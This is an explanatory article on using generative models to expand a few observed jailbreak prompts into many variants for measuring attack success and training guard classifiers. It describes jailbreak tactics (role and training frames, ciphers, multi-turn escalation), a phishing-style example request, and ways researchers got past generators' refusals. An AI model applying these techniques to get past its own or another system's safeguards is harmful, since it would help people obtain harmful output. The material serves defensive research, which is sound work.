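# Expanding small sets of malicious prompts with generative models, for risk analysis and adversarial training

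## What is a malicious prompt, and why expand a small set of them?

A malicious prompt is an input meant to make a language model give harmful help or break its rules. Developers test their models against such prompts and train the models to refuse them. For a new kind of attack, though, a developer often has only a few examples, and may use a generative model to write many more. The original prompts, which people either observed in use or wrote themselves, are called seeds. The model that writes the new prompts is the generator, and the new prompts are variants, which keep chosen features of a seed and change others. In risk analysis, developers use variants to estimate which features of a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. In adversarial training, they use variants to train a model, or a filter in front of it, to stop attacks that were not in its training data.

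### Intent, structure and the other basic terms

The simplest malicious prompts ask outright for something harmful, and safety-trained models usually refuse them. A jailbreak is a malicious prompt worded or framed to get past that training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as a modified prompt P′ that an attacker submits in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to a request P, which the model's makers trained it to refuse.

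A sender might ask for a message that would trick a bank customer into revealing a password, and present the request as staff-training material. The intent of this prompt is the harmful result it asks for, a deceptive message that works. Intent here depends only on the text, since a fraudster and an honest trainer could send the same words. The structure is how the sender presents the request, including the claimed role of a trainer, the framing as an exercise, the format of a finished message, and the order of the explanation and the request. Either can change without the other. Asking for the same deceptive message within a short story would change the structure but not the intent. The sender could also keep the training frame and ask for a list of warning signs to help staff recognise such a message, which would be a harmless request in nearly the same vocabulary. A harmless prompt that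 resembles a malicious one in wording or form is a contrast prompt.

The bank-password request is hard to classify because its framing suggests security awareness training, while its intent suggests fraud. In its account of the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic lists security awareness training among the benign uses the filters should allow. It puts fraud and scams outside the scope of these filters and leaves some such topics to separate ones.

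The target model is the model whose answers a developer wants to test or protect. Many products add a guard classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Guards can be much smaller than the models they run beside. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. A malicious prompt can therefore fail because the guard blocks it or because the target model refuses it.

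A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of malicious prompts that draw an answer the judge labels harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate should be treated as an estimate of a probability, which depends on choices that a percentage alone doesn't show. It depends on which population of prompts the tested ones are supposed to represent. It also depends on how closely the judge matches the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks the developer's policy. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success for the attacker and did not grade its accuracy, so a judge with their rule would score a clumsy, useless bank message the same as a convincing one. The number of tries also affects the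 probability. A prompt with a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer on a single try has about a 64% chance of drawing at least one over twenty independent tries.

### Why examples are few when they matter most

A new attack tends to surface in only one or a few reports. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a recent case in which Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considered the behaviour borderline and said it exposed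 no unusual capability, but one report of one technique had still forced it to add a new classifier within three weeks. The post doesn't describe the classifier's training data, so it illustrates a situation where expansion would be attractive but isn't evidence for expansion itself.

The security firm Sangfor routinely faces the same pressure. Ming and colleagues describe how its defenders learn of new jailbreak techniques from client feedback, internal testing, recent preprints and security forums, and need at least 30 examples of a technique before they pass it on for training. Under the older manual process, each new threat took 40 to 90 hours of work over a few days to two weeks, and the team could handle three or four a month, while new variants of attacks appear daily.

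Paying experts to find more examples is of limited help. Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug-bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The Turkish news site Haberler.com repeated the figure in *Claude Fable 5'in güvenlik korumalarının kırıldığı iddia edildi*, alongside one researcher's claim to have bypassed the safeguards within 48 hours. Working examples also become scarcer as defences improve. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that 130 jailbreaks collected by the security firm 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are the firm's own counts, and the last is a minimum because the suspension cut testing short. If the trend is real, it is good for users but gives defenders fewer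 examples to learn from.

The richest source of genuine attacks is the traffic of deployed products, most of which is private. Researchers outside the large companies use open collections instead, such as WildChat, a set of user queries to ChatGPT. But *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that WildChat's makers filtered it for inappropriate content, which makes it a poor source of malicious prompts, though it is a fair sample of ordinary requests. Generated prompts can also raise privacy problems. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on synthetic expert conversations, warns that generating text from real data does not by itself guarantee privacy, since the output may copy the input.

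### What ten prompts can show

Suppose a developer has ten seed prompts like the bank-password one, sends each to the target model once, and gets two harmful answers. The measured attack success rate is 20%, but with so few prompts, the true rate could be quite different.

The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For a proportion p measured on n prompts, it is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it runs from −5% to 45%, although a rate can't be negative. With no harmful answers in ten, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to give one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates. The intervals missed the true rate more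 often than they should have. Even at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

Better methods exist. The Clopper–Pearson interval asks which true rates are compatible with the count. Its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer harmful answers in ten would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which two or more would be equally rare. Bowyer and colleagues find it somewhat too wide and recommend either the Wilson score interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that every rate is equally likely. Applied to the ten seeds, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

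| Method | 2 harmful answers in 10 | 0 harmful answers in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | −5% to 45% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3% to 56% | 0% to 31% |
| Wilson score | 6% to 51% | 0% to 28% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 6% to 52% | 0.2% to 28% |

The choice among the last three hardly matters, because on any of them the developer cannot tell a model that complies one time in fifteen from one that complies half the time.

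A small set gives weaker evidence about the effect of particular features of a prompt. Suppose five of the ten seeds use the staff-training frame, and both harmful answers come from those five. This could easily be chance, because even if the frame made no difference, both harmful answers would fall in the same group of five in four cases out of nine.

A thousand independent prompts with the same 20% rate would shrink the interval to about 18% to 23%. Expansion is appealing for risk analysis because it can supply that many prompts, but they aren't independent. A hundred variants of one seed resemble each other, so a thousand variants of ten seeds carry less information than a thousand unrelated prompts. Seeds taken from reported attacks will also tend to overstate how often attacks of that kind succeed, because people report the prompts that worked.

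A short list is also unreliable because which of its prompts succeed depends partly on chance in the target model's training, at least in small models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models of one billion parameters each, many of which differed only in the random numbers used in training, and collected 20 answers from every model to each of a shared set of jailbreaks. When two models shared their initial training and differed only in the randomness of their later safety training, their per-prompt rates of non-refusal correlated at 0.984. When their initial training runs also differed, though on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811, and the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs.

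### What a model learns from ten texts

Ten examples are too few for training because too many rules fit them. If all ten bank-password seeds came from the same reporter, they probably share some words and a tone. A guard classifier could classify all ten correctly by flagging any prompt that mentions both staff training and customer passwords. It would then block a prompt about a bank's real awareness course but allow one that asks for the same deceptive message as a story.

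*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, calls this problem the keyword-shortcut failure. Its remedy is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary, and change only the intent. Ming and colleagues likewise note that if the harmless training examples come from unrelated traffic, the guard can do well in training just by recognising the topic.

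More text alone does not fix this. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3Guard, a finished guard model trained on far more than ten examples. The researchers computed how the guard's internal activations shift as a request's wording becomes more explicit, then added that shift while the guard read harmful requests. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 91%, though the requests stayed the same. A random shift of equal size did almost nothing, while a shift computed only from harmless chat prompts raised the share to 96% at a stronger setting. The result comes from one guard and one intervention, as the paper cautions, but it suggests that a guard can rely heavily on explicit wording. Generating a thousand equally explicit variants would only reinforce that reliance, because variants help to the extent that they vary the features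 the guard should ignore.

### Expansion and automated red teaming

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model fail, and in automated red teaming a model does the searching. Expansion uses most of the same methods for a different purpose. Peng and colleagues, who call their version of expansion "jailbreak proliferation", explain that automated red teaming looks for novel and diverse attacks, whereas proliferation generates variants of an attack already seen. A developer who wants to stop future rewordings of the bank-password request needs expansion, but one who wants to know whether there are related attacks not yet seen, such as in other languages or over long conversations, needs automated red teaming.

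Expansion and red teaming have different origins. Expansion comes from data augmentation, the old practice of adding altered copies of training examples, for instance with synonyms swapped in, so that a classifier sees more wordings under the same label. Red teaming began with human annotators, who wrote test inputs by hand or filled in templates with code, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes. This work was slow and expensive.

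In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote test questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The first model generated half a million questions from a one-line instruction with no examples, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for every offensive reply. In the most aggressive setting, this raised the rate above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

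Another of their methods is close to expansion. They put five earlier questions into the instruction, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and asked the model for more. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the original half million, with similar diversity. Unlike in expansion, the model had written the examples itself, and no person had observed an attack. A year later, Wei and colleagues supplemented 32 curated harmful prompts with 317 that GPT-4 had written from a few examples, mainly to check that their results held on a larger set.

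A variant should keep whatever is new about the seed. Peng and colleagues kept the style of an observed jailbreak and changed the harmful behaviour it asked for, because a filter had to learn the style. Ming and colleagues do much the same when a known harm appears in an unfamiliar form. When the harm is new and the phrasing is ordinary, they keep the category of harm and vary the topic and framing. For the bank-password request, a developer worried about the training frame would use it to ask for other kinds of fraud, while one worried about password theft would keep the theft and change the frame.

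Current systems often combine search and expansion. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, first uses 74 open models to write risky and harmless pairs from a description of each risk, without seeds, and then augments seeds in a separate stage.

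## How does a model turn a few malicious prompts into many?

A generator writes a variant by keeping some parts of a seed prompt and replacing others. The replacements may come from a list of other harmful requests, a library of tricks taken from real conversations, a tree of harm categories, a set of written rules, or the generator itself, which imitates the examples it is given. The source largely determines how many seeds a developer needs and how much the variants differ from them. Most of the systems below date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones they attacked, but recent systems such as SingGuard-NSFA still use similar procedures.

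### Imitating an observed jailbreak

Peng and colleagues give the generator one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. They instruct it to summarise the jailbreak's strategy briefly, then write a new prompt that applies the same strategy and structure to the new request. Asking for the summary first is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

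The summary of the bank-password seed might be that a person who claims to train bank staff describes an exercise and asks for a finished message to use in it. For a new request about invoice fraud, the generator would keep the trainer, the exercise and the request for a finished text, but replace the bank, the customer and the password with a supplier, an accounts department and a payment. A guard classifier trained on many such variants could no longer rely on the words "customer password", because most of the harmful examples would not contain them.

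Peng and colleagues' benchmark covers six strategies, including writing a harmful request in a cipher, hiding it in unfinished code, and leading a conversation towards it over several turns. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to generate 1,000 attempts for each strategy, divided evenly among different harmful requests. This produced about 6,000 malicious prompts for each of two target models and about 5,000 for a third, GPT-4o, on which one strategy never worked.

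Even when the team had several examples, they put only one in each instruction, because they assumed that a defender cannot tell which reported jailbreaks share a strategy. A developer with ten unsorted reports is in this position. However, a single example gives the generator little evidence of which features are essential to the strategy and which are accidental. If the only staff-training seed opens with an apology, the summary may treat the apology as part of the strategy.

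When a seed is a whole conversation, the generator writes both sides of a new one. If a conversation is too long for the generator to read, the procedure drops turns from the beginning until the rest fits. This could matter for attacks that escalate gradually, because their harmless opening is part of how they work.

The generator often produces unfaithful variants. Peng and colleagues report many and print two. In one, the assigned request was for a bomb made from household items, but the finished prompt asks for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. The prompt kept its framing but lost its harmful intent, an example of intent drift, in which the harmful intent is lost or changed during generation. A third variant is listed as faithful under the heading of identity theft, but its text concerns suicide. Either the heading is wrong or the variant drifted from one harm to another,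 and a check for harmfulness alone would have missed the mismatch.

### Separating the request from the tactics

A model that imitates an example prompt copies its whole strategy. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead splits a jailbreak into a plain request and a list of tactics, which are the individual devices that make up its structure, such as an assigned role or an unusual output format.

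Their first stage builds a library of tactics from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The team took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model, and kept those whose answers the guard classifier Llama Guard judged harmful. This removed requests so plainly harmful that even light training stopped them, and left about 16,850 prompts. More than half came from a version of WildChat that still contained flagged conversations, unlike the filtered collection that Peng and colleagues describe.

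The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. For each prompt in the full set, GPT-4 then wrote out the plain request, identified the known tactics, and proposed any new ones, quoting the relevant passage and giving a reason. It recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics. Some, such as putting a content warning before the harmful part or disguising harm as humour, had not appeared in earlier catalogues.

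In the second stage, a generator receives a plain harmful request and a few tactics from the library, then rewrites the request to use them. This keeps the intent fixed and varies the structure, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues do. Two filters then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

For the bank-password seed, the analysis would separate the plain request (a message that gets a customer to reveal a password) from the tactics used with it, which are the trainer's role, the stated educational purpose and the demand for a finished text. The generator could then combine the plain request with a fictional setting and a strict output format, or keep the trainer's role and add a new tactic. A developer could also keep the tactics and change the request, which is close to imitation except that the developer has an explicit list of what to preserve.

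The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tactics. The original 35 tactics form 595 pairs, and 5,688 form more than 16 million. Jiang and colleagues also used larger sets of up to seven tactics, which these totals exclude. Many combinations would be contradictory or redundant, so counting them gives only an upper limit on variety.

The conversations seem to contain more elaborate attacks than algorithms had produced. The users' prompts contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.7 in prompts from three automatic jailbreaking methods. The paper also compares its 5,688 distinct tactics with at most 162 from any of those methods, but this comparison is uneven because each method contributed only about 400 prompts.

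Jiang and colleagues used the library to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with responses. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories and the same number of harmless ones that resemble them. The team turned the harmful requests into jailbreaks by adding two to seven tactics to each. They did the same to the harmless requests, which gave 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. Without these, a model could have learned to refuse any prompt that contains role-play.

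Splitting a new seed jailbreak into tactics can miss what makes it work. Some attacks depend on how their parts fit together, which a list of tactics may not capture. A new tactic is also added to the library only if the labelling model, whether GPT-4 or another, identifies it as one.

### Filling in a tree of harms

A developer can also generate malicious prompts without a seed, by taking intents from a taxonomy (a tree of harm categories that divide into narrower ones) and structures from a separate list of strategies.

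*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM used this approach to train an open guard model. IBM's tree has four broad categories (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), 13 subcategories, and specific topics, or leaves, below those. For a given leaf, two sizes of Mixtral, an open model, wrote batches of five requests that a language model ought to refuse.

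The same generators then rewrote the plain requests using 24 strategies, in two ways. In one, they rewrote each request with each strategy in turn. The resulting prompts should share an intent and differ only in strategy, which makes the strategies easier to compare. In the other, they combined three strategies chosen at random, out of 2,024 possible combinations, partly to test whether the generator could do this.

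The rewriting instructions require the new prompt to ask for exactly the same harmful information as the old one. However, the accompanying example changes a request for offensive writing about people from one region into a request about followers of a religion. A generator that copied the example closely would make similar substitutions.

For contrast prompts, Padhi and colleagues used a different list, which gives ten reasons why a harmless request might look harmful. One is a word with two meanings, as in a question about how to smash a tennis ball. Others are a harmless target, a historical event and the privacy of a fictional character. For jailbreaks, they ran a separate process that expanded curated seeds through automated red teaming and further generation.

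*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to requests for malicious code. It starts from 13 categories, such as ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing), and adds a layer of 387 short phrases, each naming a more specific behaviour with a definition and real examples. A generator writes up to five prompts from each phrase, 1,821 in total. The paper calls these seed prompts, but they are not seeds in the sense used here because a model wrote them. For each prompt, the generator then receives five strategies chosen at random from 17 and writes up to three jailbreaks, 5,430 in total.

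The last step splits a malicious programming task into up to five smaller requests and spreads them over a conversation. Zhou and colleagues made 3,601 of these conversations and labelled every turn by how suspicious the conversation had become by then. No single message has to ask for anything harmful, so developers who use this method have to define and check intent over the whole conversation.

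Both of these systems ask for prompts directly from a topic. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, argues that this leads to repetitive prompts that miss the details of a subject. Its method starts from a published tree with six broad categories and 32 subcategories, and a model adds the leaves (320 according to the main text, 279 according to the abstract). Another model writes blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts about each leaf, and the first model then extracts prompts from these texts. An article about a crime is likely to mention its stages and materials, and the first model can turn each of them into a prompt that the topic's name alone might not have suggested.

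The extraction step produces nine types of prompt from each text, including direct questions, role-play, stories and coding tasks. Later rounds alter these prompts, for instance by changing the character in a role-play. If the model writes five texts in each of four formats for each of 320 leaves, one round gives 6,400 texts and 57,600 prompts, somewhat more than the 51,000 the paper reports. Developers can make this number as large as they like by changing the settings, so it is a poor measure of how many different attacks the collection contains. The paper also reports a 100% attack success rate against GPT-4o, but it counts a category as broken if any one prompt in it worked, whereas the usual measure is the share of prompts that work.

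These collections are not entirely independent. Padhi and colleagues took some of their strategies from WildTeaming, as did Zhou and colleagues. A guard trained on one collection and tested on another could therefore face tactics it was trained on, which would make a good score weaker evidence that it can handle new attacks.

The trees also have a gap when a developer's handful of new seeds shows a known harm in a new form. The developer could add a leaf for a new harm, but here the tree already contains the harm and it is the strategy list that lacks the form, so someone has to describe the form from the seeds first.

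### Starting from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, starts with a "constitution", which is looser than a tree and consists of two lists in ordinary language, one of permitted kinds of content and one of restricted kinds. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the restricted list covers acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list covers common medications and high-school chemistry.

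A generator writes queries that span both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, because the system has one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. A second model removes any refusals. The next stage changes the form of the examples while preserving their meaning. It translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), applies known jailbreak techniques, and combines several of these changes. For example, it could paraphrase an English question in another language and place it inside a role-play.

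Sharma and colleagues add a third source of examples through automated red teaming. They give the generator descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to write new attacks containing the queries it has already written. For very long prompts or many-turn conversations, it first writes a template, and further calls to the model fill in the blanks. The paper omits some details of the whole process to protect the system, so outsiders can follow the method but can't reproduce it exactly.

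The permitted list serves the same purpose as contrast prompts elsewhere. For bank fraud, a developer might restrict messages that trick customers into revealing passwords and permit explanations of how to recognise such messages. The generator would then write both restricted and permitted requests, often with similar vocabulary, and the later translation and rewording would apply to both. When an early version of the classifiers blocked far too many ordinary conversations, one of the remedies was a much longer permitted list.

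Rules let a developer respond to a new harm before anyone has seen an example of it, because adding a line to the constitution is enough to start generating prompts. They are a less direct way to cover a new prompt structure. A rule against deceptive messages would produce many requests for such messages, but these would use the staff-training frame only by luck unless the developer added it to the jailbreak techniques in the second or third stage.

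### Learning from three examples or fifty thousand

The simplest method is to show a generator some examples and ask for another. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022 with questions written by a model. In *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) started instead with prompts written by people, which they collected from earlier research and public websites.

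The researchers wrote an explanation of why each of these prompts works. In each round, their program gave GPT-3.5 three randomly chosen prompts with their explanations, and GPT-3.5 wrote a similar prompt and explained why it works. The program then sent the new prompt to the target model and had GPT-3.5 score the answer for harm from 0 to 10. If the score was above 5, the program added the prompt and its explanation to the collection, so they could be used as an example in later rounds. The team produced sets of 40 to 1,600 prompts on eight topics, including fraud, terrorism and suicide.

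The generating model receives three examples at once, so its output may blend their structures, and nobody specifies which features it should keep. Prompts that work then become examples for more prompts, so the collection can drift away from the originals and towards the weaknesses of the target model and the judge. This is useful for finding training material that a model still fails on, and the same team built a training loop around it. However, risk analysts can't use a set chosen for its success to estimate how often prompts of that kind succeed.

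Deng and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's answers to 240 of their generated prompts had an average harm score of 8.7, compared with 5.4 for 51 prompts handwritten by other researchers. The same version of GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, scored the answers when the team selected which prompts to keep, and served as the target in this comparison, so the gap probably overstates the generated prompts' advantage. The generated prompts also scored higher on the three other models, but by a smaller margin.

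Another approach is to train a model on malicious prompts instead of instructing it to write them. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) tests two generative adversarial networks, SeqGAN and RelGAN. In each, one network generates messages and a second classifies messages as real or generated. The first is trained to produce messages that the second classifies as real. Both SeqGAN and RelGAN are much smaller than current language models and can run on cheap hardware. For comparison, the paper also fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

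The training data came from a public game in which players tried to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. After removing near-duplicates and very short or very long messages, the researchers had 52,316 left for training, so none of these generators could have learned from ten seeds. Each generator produced 5,000 new messages. RelGAN's were closest to the originals in wording. SeqGAN's were the most varied when the researchers compared whole messages with each other, but the paper suggests that some of this variety comes from incoherent text.

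The generators ranked differently on effectiveness. In samples of 200 messages sent to a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to protect a password, a little over 20% of the players' own messages obtained information about it. The figure was 18% for the small Llama model, 9% for RelGAN, which copied the players' wording most closely, and under 5% for SeqGAN, whose messages were the most varied.

The researchers could not request a particular kind of attack from any of the three models. According to the paper, some adversarial networks can generate text by category, but training one for this task would require a large dataset of attacks sorted by type, and the researchers found no public dataset of that kind.

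### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method requires and what it preserves. Its entries are based on how each method works, not on experiments comparing the methods.

| Method | What people supply | Fidelity to an observed seed | Spread | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | One jailbreak and a list of harmful requests | Close in structure, though some variants lose the assigned intent | Wide in intent, narrow in structure | The developer chooses the request, and the generator decides what the strategy is |
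| Request plus tactics | A plain request and a library mined from thousands of prompts | Close in intent, partial in structure | Wide in structure | The developer can choose each tactic |
| Taxonomy | A tree of harms and a list of strategies | None, unless someone adds the seed's harm or strategy | Wide in intent, with structures limited to the list | Strong over which harms appear |
| Written rules | Lists of permitted and restricted content | None, unless someone adds the seed's harm or technique | Wide in topic, wording and language | Strong over the line between harmful and harmless |
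| A few examples with feedback | A small set of prompts with explanations | Loose, and weaker as generated examples accumulate | Tends towards whatever succeeds | Weak |
| A generator trained on attacks | Tens of thousands of messages | Resembles the whole collection, not a particular seed | Depends on the model, and may include nonsense | Very weak |

Only imitation and the three-example method start from just a handful of malicious prompts. The other methods put the human effort into a tree, a set of rules or a large collection, which can then be reused. For example, a developer who receives ten seed prompts about bank passwords this month and ten unrelated ones next month can apply the same tactic library to both. Jiang and colleagues have also published their data.

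Imitating the bank-password seeds suits a developer worried about their staff-training frame, though the variants will repeat any mistake the generator makes in interpreting it. If the developer isn't sure which part of the frame matters, splitting it into tactics is more informative, because the generator can then drop the trainer's role and keep the educational purpose, or the reverse. A developer worried about password theft itself could combine new tactics with translations and paraphrases, as Sharma and colleagues did.

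All of these choices involve a tradeoff between fidelity to the seed and variety. A variant close to its seed adds little to what a guard could learn from the seed itself, but one that strays far may no longer be an example of the attack, or may no longer be harmful. Making more variants doesn't remove this tradeoff, since a thousand imitations of ten seeds still use at most ten strategies.

### Why generators refuse, and what developers do about it

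Safety training teaches most generally available language models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a malicious prompt looks much like one. The prompt has to contain or imply a harmful request, sometimes with a lot of harmful detail. The model also has no reliable way to check whether a security team or a fraudster is asking, since both could send the same instructions.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues had to work around GPT-3.5's refusals to directly write prompts on subjects such as fraud. Kumar and colleagues tried two openly available models that their makers advertise as uncensored, but even these refused many of the tasks. Kumar's team then used a third model to write their source texts and an ordinary instruction-following model for the rest.

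Outright refusals are easy to spot, but if nobody removes them, a guard trained on them as examples of malicious prompts might learn to block apologies. Partial compliance is harder to detect. A safety-trained generator may use the right format but soften the request. The emergency-warning device in Peng and colleagues' example may have arisen this way, or it may be an ordinary mistake. Peng and colleagues found that more capable generators did not consistently improve the defences, and they suggest that differences in how strongly the models resist the task may be part of the reason.

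Refusals also skew the mix of prompts. If a generator refuses more often as the harm becomes more serious, the finished set will have many examples of insults and petty fraud but few of the worst requests. A developer who looked only at the total number of prompts would not notice, and a guard trained on the set could be weakest where its mistakes do the most harm. Counting refusals separately for each kind of harm would reveal the gap.

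Sharma and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. It writes restricted queries as readily as permitted ones, and it can also write the harmful answers needed to train an output classifier. They still filter its output for accidental refusals. A company that trains its own models can keep a version from before safety training, but most outside researchers lack access to one and depend on open models, which may write less convincing attacks. A helpful-only model would also answer the malicious prompts it writes, so its developer has to restrict who can use it.

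## How do teams check the variants before using them?

Teams check for four main faults. The first is intent drift, where a variant loses or changes the seed's harmful request. The second is refusals from the generator that were saved as if they were prompts. The third is near-duplicates, which repeat another prompt in almost the same words. The fourth is a shift in difficulty, where a variant is much easier or harder for the target model to handle than its seed.

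A small share of faulty variants can distort a measurement. Suppose a team expands the bank-password seeds into 1,000 variants, and 50 of them drift into harmless requests, such as how to spot a fraudulent message. If the target model answers 95% of these 50 and 20% of the other 950, the measured compliance rate (the share of prompts the model answers) is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.75%, although the true rate for malicious prompts is 20%. If a judge instead counts only harmful answers, the same 50 variants lower the result to 19%, because they add to the number of prompts but not to the number of harmful answers. If used for training, these variants would be labelled "malicious" and lead a guard to block people who want to recognise fraud.

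It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that the more demanding ones have fewer prompts to process. Searching for refusals and comparing texts take very little work. Checking intent requires a judge, and measuring difficulty requires running the target model.

### Refusals and broken outputs

Most saved refusals are short apologies, which a search for stock phrases will find. But the search can also delete real jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues describe a type that tells the model not to apologise, so its text contains the words the search looks for.

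*OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of offensive content in several media, deleted blank and corrupted outputs but kept refusals under a separate label. A team that does the same with its variants can count refusals by type of harm.

Developers who also need harmful answers, for instance to train an output classifier, can check the answers as well as the prompts. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a training set of 80,426 samples in which an answer to a harmful query was kept only if the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B classified it as unsafe. This filter removes refusals, but it also removes any harmful answer the guard misclassifies as safe. The set may therefore lack examples of the harms this guard is worst at detecting.

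### Near-duplicates

To compare two prompts, a program turns each into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so that long prompts don't score higher merely for being long. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors with no entries in common score 0.

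In the simplest vectors, each entry stands for one word. If two six-word requests share four words and every word has the same weight, their similarity is 4 / (√6 × √6), or about 0.67. TF-IDF, a common weighting method, gives more weight to words that few other prompts contain, so sharing "password" raises the score more than sharing "write".

Wei and colleagues built the larger of their two prompt sets for *Jailbroken* by asking GPT-4 for 20 harmful prompts at a time, 25 times. Each time, they showed it their 32 curated prompts in a new random order. They then compared the 500 resulting prompts using TF-IDF vectors and removed almost a third as near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.3, leaving 338. Finally, they dropped 21 prompts that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answered without any jailbreak, which left 317.

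Other teams compare embeddings, vectors from a neural network trained to place similar content close together, or use ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, relative to their lengths. The similarity thresholds differ widely. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, describes comparing each new record with everything already in the collection. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test set of matched harmless, ambiguous and malicious prompts, compares only prompts that share a harm and a type of task. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) applies the idea to images.

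| Data | What the program compares | Duplicate if the score exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | TF-IDF word vectors | 0.3 |
| *AprielGuard* | Text embeddings, and word overlap by ROUGE-L | 0.7 on embeddings or 0.9 on ROUGE-L |
| *OpenSafeIntent* | Word overlap by ROUGE-L | 0.7 |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | Image embeddings | 0.95 |

These numbers aren't comparable, because each depends on how the vectors or scores are computed. With many embedding models, even loosely related texts score well above 0.3, so a team that applied Wei's threshold to embeddings could delete most of its data. Wei and colleagues and *OpenSafeIntent* both based their thresholds on earlier papers. A team with a new kind of prompt would do better to read some pairs that score just above and just below a proposed threshold before adopting it.

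Removing duplicates is also difficult for jailbreak variants, because they are supposed to resemble each other. Two 300-word prompts that share a 288-word staff-training frame and differ only in a 12-word request have a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.96, so *AprielGuard*'s rule would discard one of them even if one asks for bank fraud and the other for invoice fraud. Teams can avoid this by comparing only the part that the generator was supposed to change. Contrast prompts pair a harmful request with a harmless one that may differ by only two or three words, so a program that pools them could delete one as a copy of the other. Teams can prevent that by removing duplicates separately within each label.

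Near-duplicates are a problem only if the team counts them as separate attacks. *OpenSafeIntent*, for example, removed near-duplicates and then used a model to write four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt, to test whether a target model behaves the same when the wording changes. Deduplication doesn't make the remaining variants of one seed independent of each other.

### Checking that the intent survived

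The simplest check for intent drift is to have a judge decide whether the variant is harmful. Zhou and colleagues had a language model label each plain request for malicious code in MoCHA as benign, suspicious or malicious and give a short reason. This removed one prompt and left 1,821. The team takes this as a sign that the generator was faithful, but a judge too lenient to detect drift would also have removed almost nothing.

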